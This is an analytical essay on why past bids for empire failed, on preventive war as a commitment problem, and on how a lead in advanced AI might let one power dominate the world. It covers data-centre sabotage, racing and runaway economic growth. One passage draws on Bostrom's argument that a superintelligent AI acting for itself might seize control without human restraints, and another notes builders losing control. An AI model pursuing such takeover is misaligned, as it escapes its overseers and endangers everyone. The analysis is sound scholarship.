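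Part of the reason was that Qin did not look like the main threat until late. Qi was the leading power after 341 BCE, and Qin caught up with it only in 288. Four years later an alliance crushed Qi, which left Qin as the obvious danger, but by then most of the other states were badly weakened. The central puzzle in Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China* is why these states combined successfully against Wei and Qi but not against Qin.

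Qin also worked to keep them apart through deception and bribery. In 312 BCE it faced an alliance between Qi and Chu, the two strongest states of the time. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. The furious king of Chu launched two badly planned attacks on Qin without Qi's help, and lost 600 *li* of his own land.

Distance was an obstacle for a state on the western edge, so Qin expanded in small steps, taking nearby land first and using it as a base for the next campaign. It also killed captured and defeated soldiers in huge numbers so that its enemies could not recover. By 257 BCE it held about half the territory in the system. In its final campaigns, it conquered Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. These states were easier to absorb because they had centralised administrations, so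 Qin could take over the existing offices and turn each kingdom into prefectures and counties.

Qin was also lucky that its rivals concentrated on Qi for so long, and that their courts could be persuaded to dismiss their best generals. Zhao held off a Qin invasion for two years until bribed officials had its commander removed, and it then suffered a crushing defeat in 260 BCE. In 247, an alliance under a single general from Wei drove Qin back to the Yellow River. Qin paid officials to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, and the king of Wei dismissed him. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after that. So Qin was not yet certain to win when it held half the territory, and a less suspicious king might have changed the result.

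### Why the bids for Europe failed

The Habsburgs gained their power largely by inheritance. A series of marriages and early deaths left Charles V with Spain, the Low Countries, Austria and much of Italy by 1519. France fought the family for generations and co-operated with the Ottoman Empire against it, as balance-of-power theory predicts.

The Habsburgs also governed much less effectively than Qin. According to Hui, both they and the French hired mercenaries through private contractors, borrowed heavily, and sold public offices. These methods raised armies quickly but gave away future revenue. Spain's crown repeatedly defaulted, and in 1576 its unpaid soldiers sacked Antwerp, a city in its own territory. The Habsburgs' lands were also scattered across Europe, so money and troops had to travel long, vulnerable routes. Hui describes the resulting stalemate as a balance of weaknesses. Neither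 side could defeat the other decisively, and even the winners struggled to profit from conquered land.

She thinks this could have gone differently. In the 1440s Charles VII of France created a standing army and sharply raised taxes, much as the early Chinese contenders had done. But he kept mercenaries in the infantry and went on selling offices. When his successors invaded Italy in 1494, they relied on those easier methods instead of building a stronger administration, and their rivals copied them.

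The French Revolution swept many of these arrangements away. France introduced conscription, national taxation and promotion on merit, and by 1810 Napoleon controlled most of the continent. Hui thinks he came close to repeating Qin's success. Balancing did more to stop him than it had to stop Qin. The revolution alarmed every monarchy in Europe, while Qin's reforms had looked much like earlier ones. Britain, protected by the sea and with an excellent system of public credit, could pay other states to change sides.

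Most of the states Napoleon conquered had weak governments, which were also harder to take over than the centralised Chinese kingdoms. He depended on allies for men and money, so he could not destroy defeated armies as Qin did. About half of the 600,000 troops he assembled against Russia in 1812 came from allies. Qin had once raised 600,000 from its own population, although all the warring Chinese states together had perhaps 20 million people, fewer than the roughly 25 million in France alone. Prussia and Austria were able to rebuild their armies, and they turned on him after the disaster in Russia.

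Some scholars conclude that overexpansion defeated Napoleon, rather than balancing. Several states joined him for long periods, and he chose to invade Russia in 1812. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule everybody must eventually attack neutrals and allies as well as enemies. This is a strong reply because it makes the two explanations hard to separate. Still, a more patient ruler might have kept most of Europe for longer.

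Germany's two world wars do not fit the theory equally well. In 1914 Germany faced an alliance of France, Russia and Britain that had formed before the war, although historians disagree about whether Germany was trying to dominate Europe. In the 1930s other powers were slow to balance against it. Britain and France let Hitler take Austria and much of Czechoslovakia, and in 1939 the Soviet Union agreed to divide Poland with him. By mid-1941 Germany and its partners held most of the continent. The full coalition formed only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June and declared war on the United States in December.

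Distance helped stop the German army near Moscow, about 1,000 kilometres from where it had started. Germany's brutal occupation also provoked resistance that tied down troops. Hitler's choice to go to war with both the Soviet Union and the United States within six months was lucky for everybody else. The historian Ludwig Dehio, whose argument Kaufman and colleagues discuss, thought Europe had stayed divided because new powers kept entering from its margins, above all Russia and the United States. Without them, the states at the centre of Europe would probably not have been strong enough to defeat Germany.

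In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel gives luck a smaller role in explaining why no empire reunited Europe after the western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century. Rome had ruled about four-fifths of Europe's people, and no later state came near that share for long. He argues that Rome rose under conditions that did not return. Rome could mobilise an unusually large share of Italy's men, it gained control of the Mediterranean early, and the peoples to its north and west had no strong states.

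After Rome fell, the kings who replaced it let its tax system decay and rewarded soldiers with land. Power was divided among kings, nobles, bishops and towns, and no ruler could pay for an army large enough to reconquer the rest. In northern China, by contrast, rulers rebuilt taxation and conscription, and the Sui dynasty reunited the country in 589. Scheidel thinks geography also mattered. Europe has a broken coastline and several mountain ranges, and most of it is far from the Eurasian steppe, whose mounted armies pushed neighbouring societies to form large states. He concludes that small changes to events would not have been enough for Justinian, Charlemagne, the Mongols, the Habsburgs or Napoleon to succeed.

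Hui is more sceptical about geography, because the lands Qin united also had mountain ranges and great rivers. But she and Scheidel agree that the ability to tax and conscript was crucial. They disagree mainly about how easily Europe could have acquired it. Scheidel's evidence seems stronger for the medieval centuries, when no European ruler had much of an administration. By 1810 France had one, so it is harder to be confident that Napoleon was bound to fail.

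### Why no empire has been global

Even successful conquerors stopped far short of the whole world. Around the first century CE, the Roman Empire and Han China each contained perhaps a quarter of humanity, and neither could attack the other. In 97 CE a Chinese general sent an envoy named Gan Ying towards Rome. He reached the Persian Gulf or somewhere near it, heard how long the sea crossing might take, and turned back.

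Slow communication limited what a ruler could govern, even where an army could reach. In the age of sail, a letter from London to Calcutta took around five months, so an official who asked for instructions might wait most of a year for a reply. Distant governors had to make their own decisions, and a central government could easily lose control of them. Kaufman and colleagues argue that empires grew when rulers found better ways to administer territory and to move people and messages.

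Whether a sea blocked expansion therefore depended on the empire. The Aegean and the Hellespont were serious barriers to Persia, but Rome used the whole Mediterranean as a supply route. Oceans were barriers until Europeans had ships that could cross them reliably. By then several European states had such ships, and they competed for colonies instead of leaving them to one power.

Territory also took a lot of resources to hold. Qin had no rivals left in China to balance against it, but expansion still burdened its subjects, who had to provide taxes, labour and military service as it pushed outwards on several frontiers. Rebellions broke out after the First Emperor's death, and the dynasty fell within about fifteen years of conquering its last rival.

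When an empire absorbed its neighbours, it came to border new peoples. Tribes that had been too distant to matter came under pressure from it, and some responded by forming states. This is one reason why no regional conquest grew smoothly into a global one.

### Which of these limits remain?

Slow communication is no longer an obstacle, because a government can send an order anywhere on Earth in seconds. Distance matters much less than it once did for destroying things, since a long-range missile can reach another continent in about half an hour. It still matters for occupying a country, which requires people and supplies on the ground. The United States could reach Afghanistan easily in 2001 but left twenty years later without having secured the government it supported.

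Scholars disagree about whether holding territory still costs more than it yields, and Kaufman and colleagues cite both sides. Factories and skilled workers are worth taking if the workers can be forced to work, but such workers may be harder to exploit than farmers tied to their land. Nationalism has also made territory harder to hold. The belief that nations should govern themselves helped to break up the European colonial empires, and it would give a world conqueror trouble almost everywhere.

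Outside powers are the limit that has disappeared most completely. All states now belong to one system, so no equivalent of Russia or America can enter from outside to rescue the losers. The number of independent polities has also fallen. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, a study of the sizes of settlements and states, traces this change over 12,000 years, from many small bands, tribes and chiefdoms to far fewer, larger polities, with many reversals. The political scientist Alexander Wendt predicts that this trend will end in a world state, but fewer and larger states could also be better able to defend themselves.

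Nuclear weapons are a limit that earlier conquerors did not face. Apart from the few years when only the United States had them, they have let a weaker state that has them threaten an invader with enormous damage. Such a state does not need other states to act with it, so it avoids the problem that ruined the alliances against Qin, but its weapons must be able to survive a first strike.

The period since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 is one test of global balancing. The United States was far stronger than any other state, and Waltz expected others to combine against it, but for many years no major military alliance formed to do so. Some scholars described diplomatic resistance to American policy as "soft balancing", while critics replied that it was ordinary friction. China's later military build-up looks more like internal balancing, although a country whose economy grew so quickly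 might have built a large military anyway. The United States never controlled the foreign policies of China or Russia, so the lack of an alliance against it does not show that other states would have accepted world rule.

### How much can the record tell us?

The regional cases are good evidence that balancing can fail. They are weaker evidence about the chance of world conquest, partly because there are few of them and they influenced one another. Qin copied Wei, the Han dynasty inherited Qin's administration, and Napoleon's enemies adopted some of his reforms. Rome, Persia and Assyria also belong to one connected history of the Mediterranean and the Middle East. Eight such case studies therefore provide less information than eight independent ones would.

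The absence of any past world state is weak evidence against a future one, since for most of history nobody could have governed one. Telegraph cables connected the continents only in the second half of the nineteenth century, and intercontinental missiles arrived in the 1950s. Suppose that since the telegraph there had been a constant 20% chance per century of one power gaining control of the world. The chance of this not happening in the first 150 years would still be about 72%. The record since then therefore fits a risk of that size almost as well as a much smaller one.

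## Why might a power try to dominate the world before its rivals can?

States have built empires out of greed, ideology and their rulers' vanity, but a state might also try to control the world out of fear. If a rival is growing fast and may one day dictate terms to everyone, a state that is still ahead has a reason to take control first. Pre-emptive domination means seizing control of the world to prevent a rival's control or some other catastrophe. Even a government that would otherwise be content with what it has can have this motive.

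### Preventive war as a commitment problem

War is hard to explain if both sides are rational, because it destroys things they could have divided between them. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. He found two main reasons why they might fight anyway. They may bluff about their strength and resolve, so that neither knows what the other would accept. Or they may know what to agree on but be unable to trust each other to keep the deal, since no higher authority will enforce it. This second reason, called a commitment problem, can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks while it is still ahead.

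A rising state might promise its rival never to exploit its future strength. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, both states would prefer such a guarantee to war, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. Even if the rising state intends to keep its word, it may find ten years later that it can demand more and get it.

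Fearon argues that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect anyone to invade. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of more of the Gulf's oil would have given it a lot of bargaining power. A declining state can have this reason to attack even when both sides judge each other's strength and intentions correctly.

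### A worked example

Suppose a leading state would win a war with probability 0.9 today, but only 0.2 once its rival finishes growing. The two states divide something worth 1 in each period. Whoever wins a war takes all of it from then on, and each side loses c by fighting.

If there are two periods, fighting now is worth 0.9 × 2 − c, or 1.8 − c, to the leader. If the leader keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period the rival could fight and expect 0.8 − c, so the rival will not settle for less. That leaves the leader at most 0.2 + c in the second period, so the most it can count on from peace is 1.2 + c in total. The leader therefore fights if c is below 0.3.

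Both sides could do better by agreeing than by fighting. If c is 0.2, fighting gives the leader 1.6 and the rival nothing. If the leader instead took everything in the first period and 0.7 in the second, it would get 1.7 and the rival would get 0.3. But the rival could get 0.6 by fighting in the second period, so it would break the agreement. The leader expects this, so it fights in the first period.

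| | Two periods | Ten periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value to the leader of fighting now | 1.8 − c | 9 − c |
| Best peace it can count on | 1.2 + c | 2.8 + c |
| It fights if c is below | 0.3 | 3.1 |

With a horizon of ten periods, the leader will accept losses from war about ten times as large. The rival can still give up everything in the first period, but that concession matters much less when nine more periods will follow. A ruler who expected to control the world for a thousand periods would fight if the losses from war were below about 350.

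This result depends on treating the cost of war as a fixed sum. Measured as a share of the whole prize, the threshold rises only from 15% over two periods to 31% over ten, and it never exceeds 35%. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, measured the cost as the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If the states care almost as much about the distant future as about the present, they fight when

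shift in the chance of winning × fraction that survives > fraction destroyed.

With a shift of 0.7, the leader fights if war would destroy less than about 41% of the prize. So the hope of a very long reign strengthens the motive for war most when the damage is temporary, because a ruler who expected to inherit a permanently ruined planet would have less reason to attack.

The example also assumes that the winner keeps the prize for good. A real victor that only destroyed a rival's army would face the same problem again when the rival recovered or a third state began to rise. To keep the prize, the victor would have to stop any other state from recovering or rising, so a preventive war could grow into an attempt at permanent domination.

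A rising state can sometimes avoid being attacked by limiting its own strength. Fearon interprets an old custom of European diplomacy this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did, which reduced their rivals' incentive to attack. Provinces are fairly easy to trade, but the custom would be harder to apply to a technology that gives its first owner an overwhelming lead.

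### Does the model fit real wars?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon concludes more cautiously that fear of decline made German leaders readier to risk a war in 1914, but probably did not cause the war by itself. They feared the growth of Russia's army, and Russia could not have credibly promised restraint in the Balkans. But the German leaders also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia.

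The model fits the Second World War less well. It implies that a rising state should keep the peace while its strength grows. But Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan went to war while they were weak and rising. These were two of the most serious bids for domination in modern history, so fear of a rising rival can be only one of several motives.

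Powell also shows how a government can gain from a war that leaves its country worse off. If winning a war would make the ruling faction more likely to stay in office, the faction may prefer a large share of what remains after the war to a smaller share of what the country would have had in peace. Its domestic opponents could try to prevent the war by promising to treat the faction well once they were in office, but, like a rising state, they might break that promise once they had power.

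### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest thing to a world-scale test of the model began in August 1945, when the United States used two atomic bombs against Japan. No other country had atomic bombs until the Soviet Union, its main rival, tested one in August 1949. The United States knew its large lead would not last, but it did not attack the Soviet Union.

The United States first tried to give up its monopoly on atomic bombs on its own terms. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, from the uranium mines onwards, and inspect for secret programmes. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs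 first and rejected the plan.

Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its chance of a bomb while the United States still had bombs and a friendly majority at the United Nations. Fearon describes a similar case from 1939, when Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to Stalin because it feared he would use them to press for more.

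American leaders had several reasons not to strike, including a military position much weaker than their nuclear monopoly suggests. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen in mid-1947, and it had sent most of its wartime army home. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack with 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. The Red Army would still have been able to advance into Western Europe.

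They also thought they had more time. In 1949 American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, about four years after the actual first test. The diplomat George Kennan argued that patient containment would be enough, because Soviet leaders believed history was on their side and were in no hurry to fight.

Moral objections also mattered. The policy document NSC-68 rejected preventive war in April 1950. In a passage quoted in the philosopher David Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* (2002), it said many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It warned that many people at home, and even more abroad, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order after a victory. NSC-68 was written eight months after the Soviet test, so it is better evidence of how officials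 thought about preventive war in general than of why they held back in 1946.

In the model's terms, the chance of winning was well below 0.9, the costs were high, and the shift in power seemed slower than it was. American restraint is therefore weak evidence about what a government would do with a more decisive lead and a clear deadline. However, the model leaves out moral objections, which appear to have had some influence.

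### What Bertrand Russell advocated

The philosopher Bertrand Russell is the best-known supporter of using the American atomic monopoly to create a world government. He was famous for opposing the First World War, but Blitz describes him as believing that nearly all wars were evil and a few were necessary. Russell expected an atomic arms race to end in a catastrophic war, which he thought only a world government with the most modern weapons could prevent. He regarded the Soviet Union as the main obstacle to such a government.

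Bertrand Russell's record on war with the Soviet Union is more complicated than the call for an immediate attack that many people remember. On 1 September 1945, according to a chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, he wrote in a private letter that preventive war was the only way to save the world but that he would never advocate it. That October he proposed in a magazine that the Western powers form a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join. He argued that a refusal could justify war if the war could be won without exhausting the victors, the new government was democratic, and its purpose was to make later wars less likely.

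The philosopher Ray Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, sorted Russell's statements by how he expected the Soviet Union to respond. From 1945 to 1947, Russell publicly favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war and said that it would probably give way. He became less confident in 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia. That May he told his American correspondent Walter Marseille that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, but he still supported giving them an ultimatum. Perkins knows of no other statement, public or private, in which Russell recommended a threat that he expected to fail.

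Russell damaged his reputation most with a talk at Westminster School in London that November. He compared fighting the Soviet Union before it had atomic bombs, fighting it afterwards, and submitting to it, and he clearly preferred the first. Nigel Lawson, a pupil there who later became Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, remembered him advocating a nuclear attack. But Russell had supported war only if the Soviet Union persisted in its aggressive policy, and had also recommended strengthening the Western alliance so that the Russians would see they could not win. In 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his recent statements on preventive war, according to a resolution reproduced by Andrew Bone, a Russell scholar.

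Perkins calls Russell's position a conditional form of preventive war. Blitz objects to that name because Russell made the threat in order to prevent a war. The philosopher Douglas Lackey held instead that an ultimatum demanding the surrender of national sovereignty hardly differs from a plain call for war. Perkins answers that Russell wanted the Soviet Union to give up only its right to arm and make war, and would have let it remain socialist. Even that is a lot to demand of a state surrounded by stronger enemies. Russell told the BBC in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". He advocated threatening war and was willing to see the threat carried out, although he usually expected the threat alone to succeed.

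Kennan's work contained a strong argument against the threat. He warned in 1947 that public threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to back down without humiliation, even when they could see that backing down was sensible. Russell never responded to this argument, which Blitz considers a weakness in Russell's case. Albert Einstein, who shared Russell's goal, proposed inviting the Soviet Union into a world government and going ahead without it if it refused. Blitz thinks this would have failed because it put off dealing with the state that mattered most.

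Russell's urgency came from the alternatives he foresaw. In an essay published in a 1950 collection and in *The Atlantic* in 1951, he predicted that, barring something quite unforeseeable, one of three things would happen by the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government with a monopoly of major weapons. UnHerd (2021) noted that none of the three had happened. Perkins argues that Russell had underestimated the chance of peaceful coexistence, which Russell later came to support.

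The forecast failed, but his estimate of the danger may still have been reasonable, since the world may have been lucky to avoid a nuclear war. His argument shows how leaving out an alternative can make domination look necessary. If the only other options are extinction and barbarism, almost any harm done to establish world government seems acceptable. The argument is considerably weaker if even a fairly dangerous form of coexistence is also an option.

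### Would the holder of a decisive lead use it?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked what a government or other group would do with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it take complete control of the world. He treated the American nuclear monopoly as a rough precedent. The United States could have built up its arsenal and destroyed, or threatened to destroy, any rival programme with a first strike. It could also have bargained with the bomb to create a strong international government. The Baruch Plan was a version of this second option.

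Bostrom listed reasons why people might not use an advantage that would let them dominate the world. Individuals and governments usually value their first gains more than later ones, so a state will not normally bet all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much. Many people follow moral rules that forbid conquest whatever the benefits. Members of a government or research project may also fear that their colleagues will cut them out after a takeover. And a takeover may kill many people.

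He thought these restraints would have less effect on a superintelligent AI acting for itself. It might value each additional resource as much as the last, have no internal factions and feel no moral reluctance. Human users of a superintelligence might also find some restraints weaker than American leaders did in the 1940s. If they could disable an enemy's weapons without killing anyone, they would lose less by acting and have weaker moral objections to it. They might even feel obliged to act if they believed that the next group to gain the advantage would be worse.

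That belief makes Bostrom's question harder to answer from past behaviour, because a government that would never seize control for gain might still do it out of fear. Even then, its leaders might hold back because they would have to stake everything on an untested technology and could not be sure in advance that their lead was decisive.

### The case for a democratic lead in AI

Some researchers expect advanced AI to create this sort of lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. A country months ahead in AI might then end up decades ahead in weapons.

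In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should lead in AI. He compared the military value of superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons, and thought a lead of a year or two could be as decisive as the American coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. He wanted the United States to protect its AI secrets, build its data centres at home or in allied democracies, and eventually run a government AI project. He also argued that a comfortable lead would let it slow down for safety work at the most dangerous stage, which would be too risky in a close race.

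Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar plan that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, keep them from its adversaries and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support, until even its strongest opponents found it better to join than to compete. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance that democracies enjoyed when the Soviet Union collapsed.

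In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 described the United States as in a race for global dominance in AI, though it dealt mostly with infrastructure, exports and regulation.

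Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted democracies to be strong enough that no dictatorship could dominate the world, and neither proposed that one country should govern everyone else. But their plans have the same commitment problem as a rising state's promise. An American government might sincerely offer to share the benefits and respect China's independence, but Chinese leaders would still have to ask what would hold a later president to the offer once American weapons could defeat theirs. Democracy helps somewhat, because courts, elections and a free press make it harder to break a promise in secret, but these institutions are not accountable to foreigners.

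### Deterrence by sabotage

If one state's lead in AI would threaten the others, they may attack it before it gains that lead. The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to AI and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed using this threat to promote stability. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a condition called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spies and covert cyberattacks, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Since every major power could do this to the others,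 none should expect its bid to succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and build large data centres away from cities.

This could work like the old diplomatic custom of compensation, because a state that expects sabotage has a reason to limit its own rise. A threat of sabotage is also more believable than a threat of all-out war when the state making it would lose little by carrying it out. But the model suggests that the less a government stands to lose from a preventive attack, the more often it will want to carry one out. The victim may also not see the attack as limited, even if the attacker does.

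Knowing when to act is also difficult. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliating against the use of a weapon, which is hard to miss, whereas a saboteur has to recognise a dangerous AI project before it succeeds. Satellites can spot a large data centre but can't show whether it is running a better training method. In 2014 Debs and Monteiro argued that the threat of preventive war can deter a military build-up that rivals can see. When rivals can't see clearly, they may attack a programme that does not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

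### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons not to race. The paper accepts for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act mainly to survive.

A decisive advantage has to appear suddenly, or other states could catch up, and it has to overcome an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A rival that saw this coming might risk a limited attack on chip factories and data centres. A state racing for such an advantage could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, which contradicts the argument for racing; if it could hide the project, which is unlikely for one so large; or if its rivals thought they could still win, which means that the race is close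 and the state may lose it.

Winning the race could also be disastrous. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could destroy the state that built it if its builders lost control, and haste makes losing control more likely. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably undermine the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

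Katzke and Futerman describe these three dangers as successive barriers. The chances of passing them multiply, so a state with an 80% chance at each would pass all three about 51% of the time. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1 to the state, any failure 0, and an agreement in which nobody races 0.6. The state should then prefer the agreement, provided it can trust the other side. If its chance at each barrier were 90%, it would pass all three about 73% of the time, and it would want to race even if it knew its rival had stopped.

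Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on how dangerous racing is. If it is dangerous enough, the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state races only because it thinks the other will. Fearon found it far-fetched that two states would fail to co-operate for that reason alone, since they could talk to each other. If racing is safer, the states are more like his two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help them co-operate, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so their argument does not show which of these situations applies. Governments may also judge the situation differently, since one that is confident in its engineers may see a prisoner's dilemma while a more worried one sees a chance to co-operate.

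They propose that states verify one another's restraint. They think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI, and that a state could give up such a project without much harm to its economy. Earlier arms agreements worked best under those conditions. But the conditions may not hold if superintelligence emerges from the same companies, chips and data centres that serve ordinary customers. Inspectors would then have to judge how capable a commercial system was becoming, and a state asked to stop would be giving up income as well as a weapon.

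## By what routes could one power gain control of the world now?

Four routes to world control seem possible now, and each might avoid a major war. A country could outgrow all the others. A small group could seize a leading state and use its strength abroad. Somebody could take over an international body that has the power to enforce its decisions. Most people could also lose their influence gradually, without anyone seizing power. Military conquest is a fifth possibility, but nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous.

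### From a lead of months to a decisive lead

The idea that one country might outgrow the rest depends on AI speeding up research, especially research on AI itself. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, a developer could run many of them at once. They would design better systems, which would do the research even faster. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the trends behind this idea as of early 2025. Research effort worldwide was growing by less than 5% a year. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms roughly tripled what the same computing power could do each year. Improvements made to models after their initial training added roughly another factor of three. Together these trends amounted to a more than thirtyfold increase each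 year in the inputs to AI systems. Thirty times the input may not produce thirty times the discoveries, but once AI did as much research as people did, total research effort would grow much faster than it does now.

Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and each one's research speeds up tenfold once it automates the work. In the six months before its rival automates, the leader makes progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. The rival is still six months behind, but the difference in what the two can build is ten times as large as before. If progress later slows, the difference shrinks again. The leader would therefore have a limited time to turn its advantage into something its rival could not undo.

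Partial automation would give a much smaller advantage. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, research would go at most five times faster. At 95%, the limit would be twenty times. Drug development, which needs many slow physical experiments, would also speed up less than mathematics and computer science, which need few. New weapons need factories and tests, so a country could be decades ahead in designing weapons but much less far ahead in the weapons its army has.

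*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) cautions that many scenarios of AI catastrophe depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. The capability that matters most for a widening lead is AI that can run the whole research process without people. The number of competitors matters too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes leading AI research as controlled by seven large American technology companies and a handful of others, with China's government also spending heavily. This group is small, but its members compete, and any of them could take advantage of a leader's delay.

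### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how a country could turn a lead in AI into a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Countries have mostly grown exponentially in recent history, doubling their output roughly every thirty years. When two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. But if AI and robots could do all kinds of work, a country could spend its output on more of them, and they would produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy grew.

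Forethought represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is the time in years, and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so it doubles when output doubles.

For example, a leader might produce 25 units of output and the rest of the world 75. Both start growing at 3% a year. The leader's growth rate then rises with its output, while the rest of the world's stays at 3%.

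| Year | Leader's growth rate | Leader's output | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 36 | 101 | 26% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 63 | 137 | 31% |
| 30 | 30% | 250 | 184 | 58% |
| 33 | 300% | 2,500 | 202 | 93% |

The leader gains only six percentage points in the first twenty years, then sixty in the next thirteen. The equation gives infinite output soon after year 33, so it must stop being accurate at some point, as energy, materials or ideas run short. The leader could still dominate if the shortage came late enough. Forethought thinks output might eventually double in weeks, but notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth very much.

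The table also assumes that only the leader's growth accelerates. If every country had the same AI and the others traded freely with one another, they would act as a single economy three times the leader's size. Their growth would start at 9%, and they would outgrow the leader. Under these conditions, a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. If it began with 60%, with its growth starting at 3% and the others' at 2%, it would have 86% of world output after 30 years and 98% after 33.

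The United States has about a quarter of world output. Forethought points out that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The estimate makes sense if the eightfold growth applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, since a quarter share cannot itself grow eightfold. The United States and its allies already have more than half of world output, so a bloc would not need to wait for such a rise.

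### Copying, supply chains and sabotage

Real economies also depend on particular goods that only a few places can make. No country could produce advanced computer chips alone without a huge loss of output, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that make them. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output and could recover quickly if growth were fast enough. Recovery would take about nineteen months for an economy that doubled every year but 37 years for one that grew at 3% a year, so few governments would accept such a loss before growth had become extraordinary. A leader could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to cut it off to get favourable terms.

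Copying is a more serious obstacle, and it makes this the weakest step in the route. Other countries can buy, steal or imitate what a country at the frontier had to discover for itself. For example, the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on training methods from American companies. Hackers can steal designs, and engineers can take apart any chip or robot they can get.

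Forethought also explains why the leader's own companies would probably spread the technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI would be most profitable if it worked with them, for instance by telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build more robots. American companies would compete for this business, and a government that banned it would make its own country poorer in the short run.

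Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. A bloc of democracies might do this against authoritarian states by extending existing controls on chip exports. But its members would have to trust each other, because once 51% of the world had outgrown the other 49%, a majority within the bloc could outgrow the remaining members in the same way. A shared ideology might prevent that. A single country would face less of this risk because its government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

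The model leaves out military responses. Nuclear weapons would do little to stop a rival's economic growth. A state can plausibly threaten nuclear retaliation against an invasion, but few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a rise in another country's growth from 7% to 8%. That country might later use its wealth to build missile defences or find enemy submarines. Deterrence could therefore prevent open coercion for a long time but eventually fail because of the growth it did little to prevent.

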